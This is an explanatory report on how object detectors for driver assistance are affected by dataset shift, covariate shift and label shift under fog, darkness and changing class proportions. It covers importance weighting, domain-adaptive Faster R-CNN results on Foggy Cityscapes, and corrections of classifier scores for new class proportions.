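# Label shift and dataset shift in object detectors when weather and lighting change

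## How object detectors work and what can change after training

An object detector is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that finds objects of chosen classes in an image and draws a box around each. Driver-assistance systems use detectors to find vehicles and pedestrians. Developers train a detector on images in which people have already drawn and labeled the boxes, and those images come from particular streets, seasons and hours of the day. Conditions differ after deployment. There may be more pedestrians than in the training images, fog or darkness may change how pedestrians look, or both changes may occur together.

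Dataset shift is any difference between the training data and the data a model is later used on. Label shift is the case in which the mix of classes changes but the objects in each class look as they did before. Corrections exist for some kinds of shift, but each relies on some property of the data staying the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) tested six methods of estimating class proportions under several kinds of shift. No method worked well under all of them, and methods known to be robust to label shift were not necessarily robust to the others.

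### From image to boxes

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines object detection as taking an image and a fixed list of classes and returning a set of triples (b, c, s), where b is a bounding box described by four numbers, c is a class from the list, and s is a confidence score between 0 and 1. The number of triples varies by image, and an image of an empty road should yield none.

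An object can be anywhere in an image and of any size, so a detector has to choose where to apply its classifier. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) uses the network to propose these places. A convolutional network first turns the image into a feature map, a coarse grid in which each position holds a list of numbers describing that part of the image. The method places nine template boxes, called anchors, at every position, one for each combination of three sizes and three aspect ratios. An image of 1000 by 600 pixels has about 20,000 anchors. A small network then computes an objectness score for each anchor (how likely it is to contain an object of any class rather than background) and four corrections that move and stretch it. The corrected boxes are the region proposals.

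Many proposals cover the same object. The usual measure of their overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two 100-by-100-pixel boxes, one shifted sideways by 50 pixels, share 5,000 pixels out of 15,000, so their IoU is one third. Non-maximum suppression uses IoU to remove duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. With a threshold of 0.7, Ren and colleagues had about 2,000 proposals left per image, and at test time they passed at most the best 300 to a second stage. That stage assigns each proposal a class or rejects it as background, and adjusts its box again. Suppression then runs again on the final detections (*Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection*, 2020).

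One-stage detectors skip the separate proposal step. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, the original YOLO ("You Only Look Once") divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell outputs two boxes, a confidence for each box, and one set of class probabilities that assume an object is present. The final score is the box confidence multiplied by the class probability, so a low score can reflect doubt about whether an object is present or about what it is. Some recent versions also skip suppression, the step that removes duplicate detections. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) describes a detector that by default outputs at most 300 detections per image without suppression, because training assigns a single prediction to each object. A second output still uses suppression, for users who want the highest accuracy and can accept the extra time.

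### Recall, precision and mAP

Evaluators compare the detector's boxes with boxes drawn by people. A prediction is correct, a true positive, if its class is right and its IoU with a reference box reaches a chosen threshold. Each reference object can supply at most one true positive, as *Zephyron* (2026), a design study for a mobile robot, specifies. Predictions left over are false positives (FP) and reference objects left over are false negatives (FN). With TP for the number of true positives:

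precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

If a set of images contains ten pedestrians and the detector returns eight pedestrian boxes, six of them correct, precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.6. Plain accuracy suits detection poorly because it also includes true negatives, the places in an image that correctly received no box, which are hard to count. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) therefore leaves out true negatives and divides the number of true positives by the sum of true positives, false positives and false negatives.

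Precision and recall both depend on the score above which a prediction counts. *Benchmarking pig detection and tracking under diverse and challenging conditions* (2025) computes them from the n most confident predictions. As n increases, the detector finds more objects but usually also produces more false alarms. Plotting precision against recall as n increases gives a curve, and the area under it is the average precision (AP) of the class. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over the classes. Under the rules of COCO, a widely used benchmark, mAP is also averaged over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, and the evaluation program reads the curve at 101 recall values, as *HybriDLA* (2025) explains.

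If the first stage's proposals rarely fall on the true objects, no improvement to the second stage can recover them, because it only works on the boxes it receives. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026) make this argument in terms of probability in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a survey of detection across changing conditions. An experiment by Ren and colleagues helps estimate the size of the effect. They kept the second stage fixed and gave it 100 proposals per image. mAP was 55.1% with the 100 best by objectness and 44.6% with 100 drawn at random. With 1,000 random proposals it rose to 55.8%, so the drop probably occurred because 100 random proposals left too many objects uncovered.

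### Two ways to write the same data

The definitions are easier to state for image crops that each show one car or one pedestrian than for whole street scenes, where the label is a list of boxes with classes and "class proportions" are harder to define. Suppose that 10% of the crops in the training data show pedestrians. (The example and all its numbers are invented.) The input x is here the pixels of a crop, and its label y is either car or pedestrian. The source distribution p is the distribution of the training data, and the target distribution q is the distribution of the data the model receives after deployment. Dataset shift means that p(x, y) and q(x, y) differ in any way.

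The joint distribution of inputs and labels splits into factors in two equivalent ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

In the first form, we draw a crop and then find the probability of each label for a crop like that. In the second, we draw a class, with probability 0.1 for pedestrian and 0.9 for car, and then draw a crop from those that show this class. Suppose 90% of pedestrian crops and 20% of car crops are taller than they are wide. By the second form, tall pedestrian crops make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the data. Tall crops of either class make up 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 27%, and one third of these show pedestrians, so the first form also gives 0.27 × 1/3 = 9%.

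Neither form is mathematically preferable, but the direction of cause and effect may be a reason to choose one. González and colleagues note that the second form suits problems in which one predicts a cause from its effect, and a pedestrian in front of the camera causes the pixels. However, the person who later labels the crop works from the pixels alone, which is some reason to use the first form.

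### Four kinds of shift

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) presents the common kinds of shift as the replacement of one factor in p by its counterpart in q. In that spirit:

- *Covariate shift*: the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same, as when a detector trained in clear weather meets fog and one assumes that any given crop would still get the same label.
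- *Label shift*: the class proportions p(y) change while p(x|y) stays the same, as when a car moves to a city with more pedestrians who look like those in the training images.
- *Class-conditional shift*: the distribution of inputs within a class, p(x|y), changes, as when pedestrians at night appear as dark shapes with little contrast.
- *Concept shift*: the probability of the labels for a given input, p(y|x), changes, as when new annotators count a person on a scooter as a pedestrian and the old ones did not.

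The literature uses various names for these shifts. Label shift is also called prior probability shift, target shift, class-prior change and global drift, among other names listed by González and colleagues. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) credits Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) with the first attempt to standardize the vocabulary, in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, and adds that new terms have appeared since. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, restates their definition of "concept shift" as either a change in p(y|x) with p(x) fixed or a change in p(x|y) with p(y) fixed. Mohamadi, Keyvanrad and Mohammadi (2024), in *Feature Based Methods in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection*, call a change in p(y|x) "conditional shift" and use "concept shift" for drift over time. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*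 (2026) treats the two terms as synonyms.

Definitions sometimes contradict each other. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) defines label shift with p(y|x) fixed, whereas nearly everyone else fixes p(x|y). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the usual definition but illustrates it with the arrival of a new class. From here on, this report uses the four names as defined in the list above, regardless of a cited work's terminology.

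### One change, two names

The same shift can be both covariate shift and class-conditional shift. Suppose that 20% of the training crops are dark, that 90% are dark at night, and that one crop in ten shows a pedestrian, among dark and bright crops alike, by day and by night. Then p(x) has changed and p(y|x) has not, which is covariate shift. But the share of dark crops among pedestrians has also risen from 20% to 90%, which is class-conditional shift. The two names describe different factors of the joint distribution, which are related by p(x|y) = p(x) p(y|x) / p(y). If p(y|x) and p(y) both stay fixed, any change in p(x) therefore changes p(x|y) by the same factor. González and colleagues use the same kind of case, a change in the lighting for a camera, as their example of "pure" covariate shift.

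Label shift and covariate shift can also coincide. If every crop shows unmistakably what it is, p(y|x) is always 0 or 1, and having more pedestrians on the street will not change it. González and colleagues avoid the overlap by counting a shift as covariate shift only if p(x|y) changes. The overlap may matter less than it seems, since it depends on the input fully determining the label. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) calls that assumption an oversimplification because label noise and hidden factors are common.

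Label shift changes p(y|x) for ambiguous inputs. Suppose pedestrians rise from 10% to 30% of the crops, while the distribution of shapes within each class stays the same. Tall pedestrian crops now make up 27% of the data and tall car crops 14%, so the probability that a tall crop shows a pedestrian is 0.66, up from 0.33. Under a literal definition, this is also concept shift, even though the definition of a pedestrian hasn't changed.

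The type of shift can also depend on what counts as the input x. Tasche proves that label shift remains label shift when x is replaced by a simpler summary of it, while covariate shift in general does not remain covariate shift. Suppose half of the tall, sharp crops show pedestrians, but only a tenth of the tall, blurred ones do. Rain adds blurred crops without changing either share. If x records only the shape, however, p(y|x) changes, because the share of pedestrians among all tall crops falls.

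### Weights and calibration

Much of the theory of correction starts from one identity. Let f(x, y) be any quantity that one can compute for an example, such as 1 if a model gets it wrong and 0 if not, and let E stand for the average over a distribution. Then

E_q[f(x, y)] = E_p[w(x, y) f(x, y)], with w(x, y) = q(x, y) / p(x, y)

The identity follows from multiplying and dividing by p(x, y) inside the average. The ratio w is the importance weight, so an example twice as common in the target as in the source counts twice. Under covariate shift, p(y|x) cancels and the weight is q(x)/p(x), a ratio over whole images that is hard to estimate. Under label shift, p(x|y) cancels and the weight is q(y)/p(y), one number per class. The identity requires p to be above zero wherever q is, so reweighting the training data cannot make up for a class or a kind of weather it lacks.

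Suppose 10% of the source crops are pedestrians and the rest are cars. A classifier that mistakes 20% of pedestrians for cars and 5% of cars for pedestrians has a source error of 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 6.5%. If pedestrians rise to 30% in the target and the two error rates stay the same, each pedestrian crop gets the weight 3 and each car crop 7/9. The weighted source error is then 9.5%, which equals the target error. Calculating it requires the new proportions but no labels from the target. The precision of the pedestrian predictions rises from 64% to 87% because there are more pedestrians and fewer cars to mistake for them. A change in a metric is therefore weak evidence that the model has become better or worse at recognizing anything.

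A classifier is calibrated when its scores match observed frequencies. For example, 70% of the crops it gives a pedestrian score of 0.7 should show pedestrians. González and colleagues stress that a classifier is calibrated only for a particular sample, and that in general it cannot be calibrated for two samples with different class proportions. A score of one third was right for the tall crops in training, but it is much too low once pedestrians make up 30% of the crops.

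To check a detector's calibration, *Zephyron* proposes sorting its predictions into bins by score and comparing the scores in each bin with the share of boxes that are correct in both class and position. This check covers only the boxes the detector returned, so it leaves out any pedestrian without a box. mAP does not reveal a loss of calibration, because the AP of a class depends only on the order of its scores. Halving every pedestrian score would not change mAP, but a braking system set to respond at 0.5 would stop responding to almost every pedestrian.

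## Covariate shift and correction by weighting images

Suppose a developer has labeled crops from a mostly dry year and unlabeled crops from a rainy month, and wants a classifier that works in the rain. The goal is a low average loss in the rain, where the loss ℓ(f(x), y) is a number that grows as the prediction f(x) gets further from the label y. Because p(y|x) stays the same under covariate shift, the importance weight is w(x) = q(x)/p(x), and the average loss in the rain equals a weighted average over the dry year:

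E_q[ℓ(f(x), y)] = E_p[w(x) ℓ(f(x), y)]

The right-hand side needs labels only from the dry year, so the developer can minimize it by multiplying the loss on each labeled crop by w(x).

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, worked out when weighting helps. For large samples, q(x)/p(x) is the best weight if the model is misspecified, which means that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true p(y|x). If some setting does, ordinary unweighted training is best. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve has to be wrong somewhere, and the weights move its errors to regions that are rare in the target. A model that can fit the whole curve doesn't need this trade-off, and unequal weights only make its estimates noisier. Neural networks are closer to this flexible model, so weighting may help them little where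 source data are plentiful.

### Weights from a classifier

The weight is a ratio of two unknown probability densities over images. Even a 64-by-64-pixel color crop consists of 12,288 numbers, and estimating a density over that many dimensions is very hard. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* warns that estimating the two densities separately and dividing one by the other tends to perform poorly.

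Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift*, avoid both densities. They pool the source and target inputs and train a classifier to tell which set each input came from. Let s(x) be the probability it gives that x is a target input, and let n_p and n_q be the numbers of source and target inputs in the pool. By Bayes' rule, s(x)/(1 − s(x)) = n_q q(x) / (n_p p(x)), so

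w(x) = (n_p / n_q) × s(x) / (1 − s(x))

With equal sample sizes, an image to which the classifier assigns an 80% probability of being a target image gets the weight 0.8/0.2 = 4, and one at 50% gets the weight 1. If the source set is ten times as large as the target set, an image at 80% gets the weight 40, because the odds are multiplied by ten to correct for the scarcity of target images in the pool.

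The formula needs calibrated probabilities, especially near 1. With equal sample sizes, a score of 0.99 gives a weight of 99 and a score of 0.999 gives a weight of 999, so an error of less than 0.01 can change the weight tenfold. Bickel and colleagues also point out that fitting the weights first and the final classifier afterwards does not generally find the best parameters for the two together, so they train both at once. They tested this on spam filtering, text classification and landmine detection, whose inputs are much simpler than street scenes.

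### Overlap and effective sample size

Weighting cannot make up for a lack of overlap between source and target. If the training data contain no fog, raising the weights of gray, low-contrast images from clear days only has the same effect as adding more images of gray, clear days.

Without overlap, the covariate shift assumption also becomes trivial. Tasche notes that two distributions with no inputs in common always satisfy it formally, since p(y|x) and q(y|x) have no shared input on which to differ. A detector then cannot learn from the source data how to label the target.

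The weights can help detect target conditions missing from the source. If the source covers the whole target, the true weights average 1 over the source data. If 30% of target images show a kind of fog that the source lacks, they average 0.7. If the source and target don't overlap, the weights are all zero.

Overlap can also be real but thin. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 training images show fog, and that 90% of the images after deployment do. (These numbers are again invented.) Each foggy image gets the weight 0.9/0.01 = 90 and each clear one 0.1/0.99, or about 0.1. The effective sample size is

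n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size, n_eff, is the number of equally weighted images whose average would be as noisy as the weighted average, if the measured quantity has the same variance for every image. Here the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to about 81,010, so n_eff is about 12. For working in fog, the developer's 1,000 labeled images therefore give about as much information as 12 would. The formula also doesn't account for whether the ten foggy images are typical, and they may all come from one morning on one street.

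Capping the weights reduces the noise but introduces bias. Kernel mean matching, an earlier method that Bickel and colleagues review, caps each weight and chooses the weights so that the average features of the source are close to those of the target. In the example, a cap of 20 raises the effective sample size to about 22, but fog then makes up 67% of the weighted data instead of 90%.

### From weights to aligned features

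For images, the source and target distributions usually have almost no overlap. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (Bouvier, Very and colleagues, 2020) describes the shift between sets of images or texts as one between non-overlapping distributions, which makes the weights unbounded. A good classifier could then separate foggy from clear images almost without error, and nearly every source image would get a weight close to zero.

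Two images that differ in every pixel may still have similar features, the numbers that a network computes from them. Vision researchers therefore began to train networks whose features z have nearly the same distribution in source and target, p(z) ≈ q(z). They kept the classifier that tells source from target, now usually called a domain classifier, but trained the network to produce features from which this classifier cannot tell the two sets apart. When even the best possible domain classifier outputs 50% for every image, every weight is 1 and weighting the images has no effect.

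The justification comes from a bound by Ben-David and colleagues, which Bouvier and colleagues restate:

target error ≤ source error + d + λ

The term d measures how much the disagreement between pairs of classifiers changes from one set's features to the other's, and it is small when the features are aligned. The term λ is the lowest combined error that a single classifier could reach on both sets with those features. Calculating λ requires target labels, which are unavailable in the setting the method is meant for. Alignment can increase λ. For example, features that are identical for every image would align perfectly but carry no information about what the image shows. Strict alignment is also known to do harm when class proportions differ between source and target.

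### Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Object Detection in the Wild*, brought alignment to the two-stage detector of Ren and colleagues. They state the covariate shift assumption for detection outright. With I for the image, B for a box and C for its class, P(C, B|I) is the same in both domains, so a given image should yield the same detections wherever it comes from. (Whether fog and darkness respect this is a separate matter.) They then split the joint distribution in two ways:

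P(C, B, I) = P(C, B|I) P(I)

P(C, B, I) = P(C|B, I) P(B, I)

If the first factor on each right-hand side is the same in both domains, the shift must be in the second factor. The first line is then a reason to align the features of whole images, and the second line is a reason to align the features inside the boxes. Aligning either would align the other if P(B|I) were also the same in both domains, but the network learns to place boxes from source images only. Chen and colleagues expect it to be biased toward those images, so they align both.

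The image-level domain classifier gives one output for each position of the feature map, and so for each patch of the image. It addresses differences that affect the whole image, such as lighting. Classifying patches also provides many more training examples, which helps because each training step used only two images, one from each domain. The instance-level domain classifier receives the feature vector of each region proposal and addresses differences in the appearance and size of individual objects.

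Both classifiers pass their training signal to the detector through a gradient reversal layer. A network learns by computing the gradient, the direction in which a small change of its parameters would raise the loss most, and stepping the opposite way. The domain classifiers learn this way to separate source from target. The reversal layer flips the sign of the gradient before it reaches the layers that compute the features, so those layers change to make separation harder. The detector also trains as usual on the labeled source images, which keeps the features informative.

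The third addition is a consistency term. It penalizes the distance between the average of the patch outputs for an image and the output for each proposal in it. The reason is again Bayes' rule. With D for the domain,

P(D|B, I) P(B|I) = P(B|D, I) P(D|I)

If the two domain classifiers agree, P(D|B, I) = P(D|I), then P(B|D, I) = P(B|I), so box placement no longer depends on the domain. The full loss is the detection loss plus 0.1 times the sum of the consistency term and the two domain losses. Developers can remove the domain classifiers and the consistency term after training, so the adapted detector runs as fast as the original.

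Chen and colleagues tested the method on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes filmed from a car in mostly clear weather, with 2,975 training and 500 validation images. The target was Foggy Cityscapes, the same images with simulated fog. The original detector, trained only on clear images, reached 18.8% mAP in the fog (at an IoU threshold of 0.5, as in all the fog results below). Image-level alignment alone raised this to 25.7%, instance-level alignment alone to 26.3%, both together to 26.6%, and both with the consistency term to 27.6%. The benefits of the two kinds of alignment appear to overlap heavily here, since combining them adds less than one point to either alone.

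Chen and colleagues tested the method between two real datasets from different cameras. They took the best 300 proposals per image and measured how much the closest one overlapped each true object. The mean overlap was 18.8% for the original detector, 28.5% with both kinds of alignment and 30.3% when the consistency term was added. Part of the original detector's loss of accuracy therefore occurred in the first stage, before the detector had assigned any class.

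### Fog results since 2018

The 2018 figures are now mostly of historical interest. *Semantically Compatible Knowledge Distillation for Cross-Domain Object Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lists Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN at 32.0% and its own method at 57.6% on a version of the benchmark with three densities of fog. The newer method relies on pseudo-labels (predictions treated as true labels) from a teacher model built on a large pretrained network.

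It is less clear how much of this progress is due to adaptation. Kay, Haucke and colleagues (2024), in *Align and Distill*, found that earlier work had compared its methods with weak baselines. The adapted detectors were trained with strong augmentation (randomly changing the colors of training images and erasing parts of them) and used network parameters averaged over the course of training, while the unadapted detectors often had neither. Neither technique needs target images. Using both with the unadapted detector raised its result in fog by 7.2 points. Augmentation probably helps because it extends the source distribution to inputs it lacked, which is another way to make it overlap with the target distribution.

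Kay and colleagues measured a gain of at most 2.6 points from feature alignment over the stronger baseline. Self-training, in which the detector learns from pseudo-labels on target images, gained 4.6 points, and combining it with alignment added only 0.2 more. They also found that alignment made training unstable, and left it out of their own best method.

*FogTTA* (Abedi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started with a recent detector, RF-DETR. When trained only on clear images, RF-DETR scored over ten points higher in fog than any of the older adapted detectors in the comparison. Adapting it during operation added 1.5 points, and training it on labeled foggy images instead would have added 4.7. The rows below come from different detectors and test protocols, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

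| Work | Clear images only | After adaptation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, alignment | 18.8 | 27.6 | 8.8 |
| Kay and colleagues, alignment alone | 59.1 | 61.7 | 2.6 |
| Kay and colleagues, alignment and self-training | 59.1 | 63.9 | 4.8 |
| Abedi and colleagues, adaptation during operation | 56.1 | 57.6 | 1.5 |

Even these gains may be overstated. According to Kay and colleagues, all published work of this kind, including their own, used labeled target images to choose settings, although the methods are meant for cases where no such labels exist. The benchmark is also favorable to alignment because every foggy image is a copy of a clear one, with the same objects and boxes, so the class proportions in source and target are equal. In real fog the proportions may differ, for example because fewer cyclists are on the road.

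### Class proportions under covariate shift

Class proportions can change under covariate shift too, and in principle they are easy to find. Tasche gives the formula, which follows from averaging over the target inputs:

q(y) = Σ q(x) q(y|x) = Σ q(x) p(y|x) = E_q[p(y|x)]

One trains a classifier on the source data, applies it to the unlabeled target inputs and averages its scores. If the average pedestrian score in the new city is 0.2, then 20% of the crops there show pedestrians. The scores have to be calibrated and accurate where the target inputs lie. A classifier with only ten foggy images in its training data may give quite biased scores in fog. Tasche cites earlier work on both requirements.

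The formula can also fail if the classifier uses only part of the input. In the earlier example, half of the tall crops show pedestrians when sharp and a tenth when blurred. If 20% of the tall crops are blurred in dry weather and 80% in rain, the true share of pedestrians among them is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42% in dry weather and 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 18% in rain. A classifier that uses both shape and blur gives scores of 0.5 and 0.1, which average to the correct 18% in rain. A classifier that uses only shape learns in dry weather to give every tall crop a score of 0.42, so its average in rain is still 42%, more than twice the true share.

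Tasche proves that a summary of the input preserves covariate shift for every target that the source covers if and only if it is sufficient, meaning that the probability of the label given the summary equals p(y|x) in the source. The true probability p(y|x) is such a summary, so averaging well-calibrated scores is fine. A yes-or-no prediction is generally too coarse to be sufficient. In Tasche's example, the input is a single number with a bell-shaped distribution in each class. Counting the inputs above a threshold and then applying the source rates gave the wrong proportion wherever he put the threshold. Tasche suggests training many classifiers with different penalties for the two kinds of error and averaging their counts, but adds that nobody has thoroughly tested this for estimating class proportions.

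The theorem is also a problem for feature alignment. In Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN, the "image" I in P(C, B|I) is in practice the feature map, so the method needs covariate shift to hold for features as well as pixels. In the example, blur distinguishes rainy crops from dry ones, and training against a domain classifier would tend to remove it from the features. The detector would then behave like the classifier that uses only shape, giving a score of 0.42 to tall crops of which 18% show pedestrians.

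## Label shift and the correction of a classifier's scores

In the hour after a football match, a street has far more pedestrians than usual. The camera and the light have not changed, so each pedestrian looks much like those in the training data, and so does each car. Only the mix is different. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, write label shift of this kind as

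q(x, y) = q(y) p(x|y)

Some assumption about the shift is unavoidable, because unlabeled target data allow no meaningful prediction of the labels if the shift can take any form (Tasche, 2026, *Factorizable joint shift revisited*). The two most popular assumptions are covariate shift and label shift. They can lead to very different scores for the same crop, so a developer needs a reason to choose one.

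### Why appearance might stay the same

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, use cause and effect to explain why the appearance of a class need not change when its frequency does. When someone decides to write a 7, the decision produces the pen strokes and so the image. A program that reads digits has to infer the cause from its effect, which they call anticausal prediction. The process that turns an intended 7 into an image, p(x|y), has nothing to do with how often people write sevens, p(y), so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. But p(y|x) depends on both through Bayes' rule, so it generally changes when the class proportions do. Lipton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to recognition tasks, because objects cause what a sensor records.

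In other problems the input is the cause. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of predicting splicing patterns (how cells cut and rejoin the copies of a gene) from the genomic sequence. Sequences differ between species, but the basic splicing mechanism may be much the same, which is a reason to assume covariate shift.

The causal argument supports label shift only as a default assumption. Schölkopf and colleagues mention earlier work on datasets that differ in some common cause of x and y, so that p(y) and p(x|y) can both change. Nightfall is probably such a cause, since fewer pedestrians are out after dark and the images of those who remain are darker. Even after the match, label shift is only an approximation, because people in a dense crowd hide one another and more crops will show just a head and shoulders.

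The label shift assumption is safest when the developer creates the shift. Lipton and colleagues note that developers often train vision systems on equal numbers of each class, although real proportions are rarely equal. If a developer randomly discards car crops until half of the remaining crops show pedestrians, the remaining car crops are still a representative sample of the original ones.

### From source scores to target scores

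Suppose the developer knows the target proportions, perhaps from an estimate based on unlabeled crops. By Bayes' rule,

q(y|x) = q(y) p(x|y) / q(x)

Bayes' rule for the source gives p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x) / p(y), and substituting this yields

q(y|x) = [q(y)/p(y)] × p(y|x) × [p(x)/q(x)]

The last factor does not involve y, so it is the same for every class. One can drop it and divide by the sum over the classes instead, which makes the probabilities add up to 1:

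q(y|x) = w(y) p(y|x) / Σ_k w(k) p(k|x), with w(y) = q(y)/p(y)

The formula contains one weight per class and the source probabilities p(y|x), but no distribution over images. The classifier's scores serve as estimates of p(y|x). *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) cites Saerens and colleagues (2002) for the derivation.

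In the invented example, pedestrians rise from 10% of the crops in training to 40% after the match. The weight is 0.4/0.1 = 4 for pedestrians and 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 for cars. A crop with a pedestrian score of 0.30 has a car score of 0.70. Multiplying each score by its weight gives 1.2 for pedestrian and 0.467 for car, and dividing 1.2 by their sum gives a corrected pedestrian score of 0.72. The classifier's best guess for this crop changes from car to pedestrian, although the image and the network are unchanged.

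With two classes, the correction amounts to multiplying the odds of a pedestrian by 4/(2/3) = 6:

| Pedestrian score before | Pedestrian score after |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.72 |
| 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.998 |

A score of 0.10 means that the crop gave the classifier no information beyond the class proportions, so the correction raises the score to 0.40, the new proportion. Scores near 0 or 1 change little.

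Programmers often apply the correction to the logits, the raw outputs that a network converts into probabilities. *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (2025) gives a version that adds log q(y) − log p(y) to the logit of each class. In the example, this adds 1.39 for pedestrians and subtracts 0.41 for cars. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) credits Menon and colleagues with showing that such an adjustment gives the best possible classifier under label shift, and adds that with two classes it is equivalent to moving the decision threshold. In the example, a corrected score of 0.5 corresponds to an original score of 1/7, or about 0.14. With two classes, the correction doesn't change the order of the crops, so average precision stays the same. With three or more, the order can change, because the sum in the denominator depends on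 how a crop's remaining probability is split among the other classes.

Correcting the scores can help a lot when the input is ambiguous. In the earlier example, the classifier uses only the shape of a crop, and 90% of pedestrian crops and 20% of car crops are tall. In the source, a third of the tall crops show pedestrians, so the classifier does best by always answering "car". After the match, 40% of the crops show pedestrians, so this answer is wrong 40% of the time. The correction raises the pedestrian score of tall crops from 0.33 to 0.75, and the classifier now calls them pedestrians. It still misclassifies the pedestrian crops that are not tall (0.4 × 0.1) and the car crops that are (0.6 × 0.2), which together make up 16% of all crops.

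The formula requires calibrated scores, and Alexandari and colleagues stress that modern neural networks' scores are often poorly calibrated. Suppose a network gives a score of 0.02 to crops of which 10% show pedestrians. The correction then produces 0.11 instead of the correct 0.40. The original error didn't affect the network's decisions in the source, where it would label the crops "car" at either score, but it can become harmful in the target. Alexandari and colleagues therefore calibrate the scores on held-out source data before correcting them.

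Correcting scores with the wrong class proportions also causes errors. If pedestrians make up only 20% of the crops after the match, the odds should rise by a factor of 2.25, and a score of 0.30 should become 0.49. If the developer assumes 40% instead, the score becomes 0.72, and the classifier will label many crops of cars as pedestrians.

### The same weights in the training loss

*Importance Weight Estimation and Generalization in Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (Azizzadenesheli, 2020) uses the class weights in training instead. It multiplies the loss on each source example by the weight of its class, just as correction for covariate shift multiplies it by q(x)/p(x). In a training set of 1,000 crops, the 100 pedestrians then count as 400 and the 900 cars as 600.

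In theory, training with the weighted loss leads to the same scores as the correction. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the score s(y) that the model gives to the true class. For crops that look like x, the weighted loss averages −Σ w(y) p(y|x) log s(y). If the scores must sum to 1, this average is smallest when s(y) equals w(y) p(y|x) divided by its sum over the classes, which is the correction formula. The argument assumes plenty of data and a model flexible enough to give every crop the scores that minimize its average loss.

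Developers often choose class weights without a particular target in mind. They commonly make each weight inversely proportional to the frequency of its class. According to Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, this optimizes balanced accuracy, in which every class counts equally. Developers might also give pedestrians a high weight because missing one is worse than missing a car. The more heavily training weights a class, the further the model's predictions for it move from the true probabilities (*Misaligned by Design*, 2025). With a weight ratio of 99 to 1, the best score for a crop that has a 1% chance of showing a pedestrian is 0.5. That score may suit a braking decision, but other parts of the system can't use it as a probability.

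### Weights whose effect fades

Importance weights may have little effect on a deep network after long training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 small images of each from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of labeled photographs. They used 17 weightings, from 256 to 1 in favor of cats to 256 to 1 in favor of dogs, with nine random starting points for each. Early in training, the share of test images classified as dogs followed the weights. The shares then converged, and after 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, they showed no clear relation to the weights.

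The networks also came to label individual images similarly. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. This suggests that the weights did not have a strong effect. It doesn't quite show that they matter less than the random starting point, because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over the nine starting points before comparing weightings, which removes some of the noise.

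The likely explanation is that the network can fit every training image, so it faces no trade-off between cats and dogs. Once the network classifies an image correctly, the loss on that image is roughly e^(−m), where m is the gap between the logits of the right and the wrong class. A weight of 4 turns this into 4e^(−m) = e^(−(m − 1.39)), which is the loss the image would have if its gap were smaller by 1.39. That difference is substantial early in training, when gaps are small, but minor once they have grown to 20. Byrd and Lipton took their hypothesis from a proof by Soudry and colleagues for linear classifiers on data that a straight boundary can separate. Training moves the boundary toward the position farthest from the nearest examples on either side, which depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights.

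The weights might have little effect because cats and dogs are rarely ambiguous, in which case even an ideal classifier would ignore them. To test this, Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of the training images in each class the wrong label. If the images are otherwise unmistakable, an ideal classifier should then always choose the heavier class when the weight ratio is above 19. The weights still made little difference, since the network could memorize the wrong labels too.

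L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, preserved part of the weights' effect, probably because it stops the gaps from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. The weights still affected a residual network, a deeper design, after 1,000 epochs, but only with batch normalization, a step that rescales the network's internal values. The effect therefore depends on settings that have nothing to do with class proportions. Byrd and Lipton ask how to choose the strength of an L2 penalty so that a weight of 4 has its intended effect.

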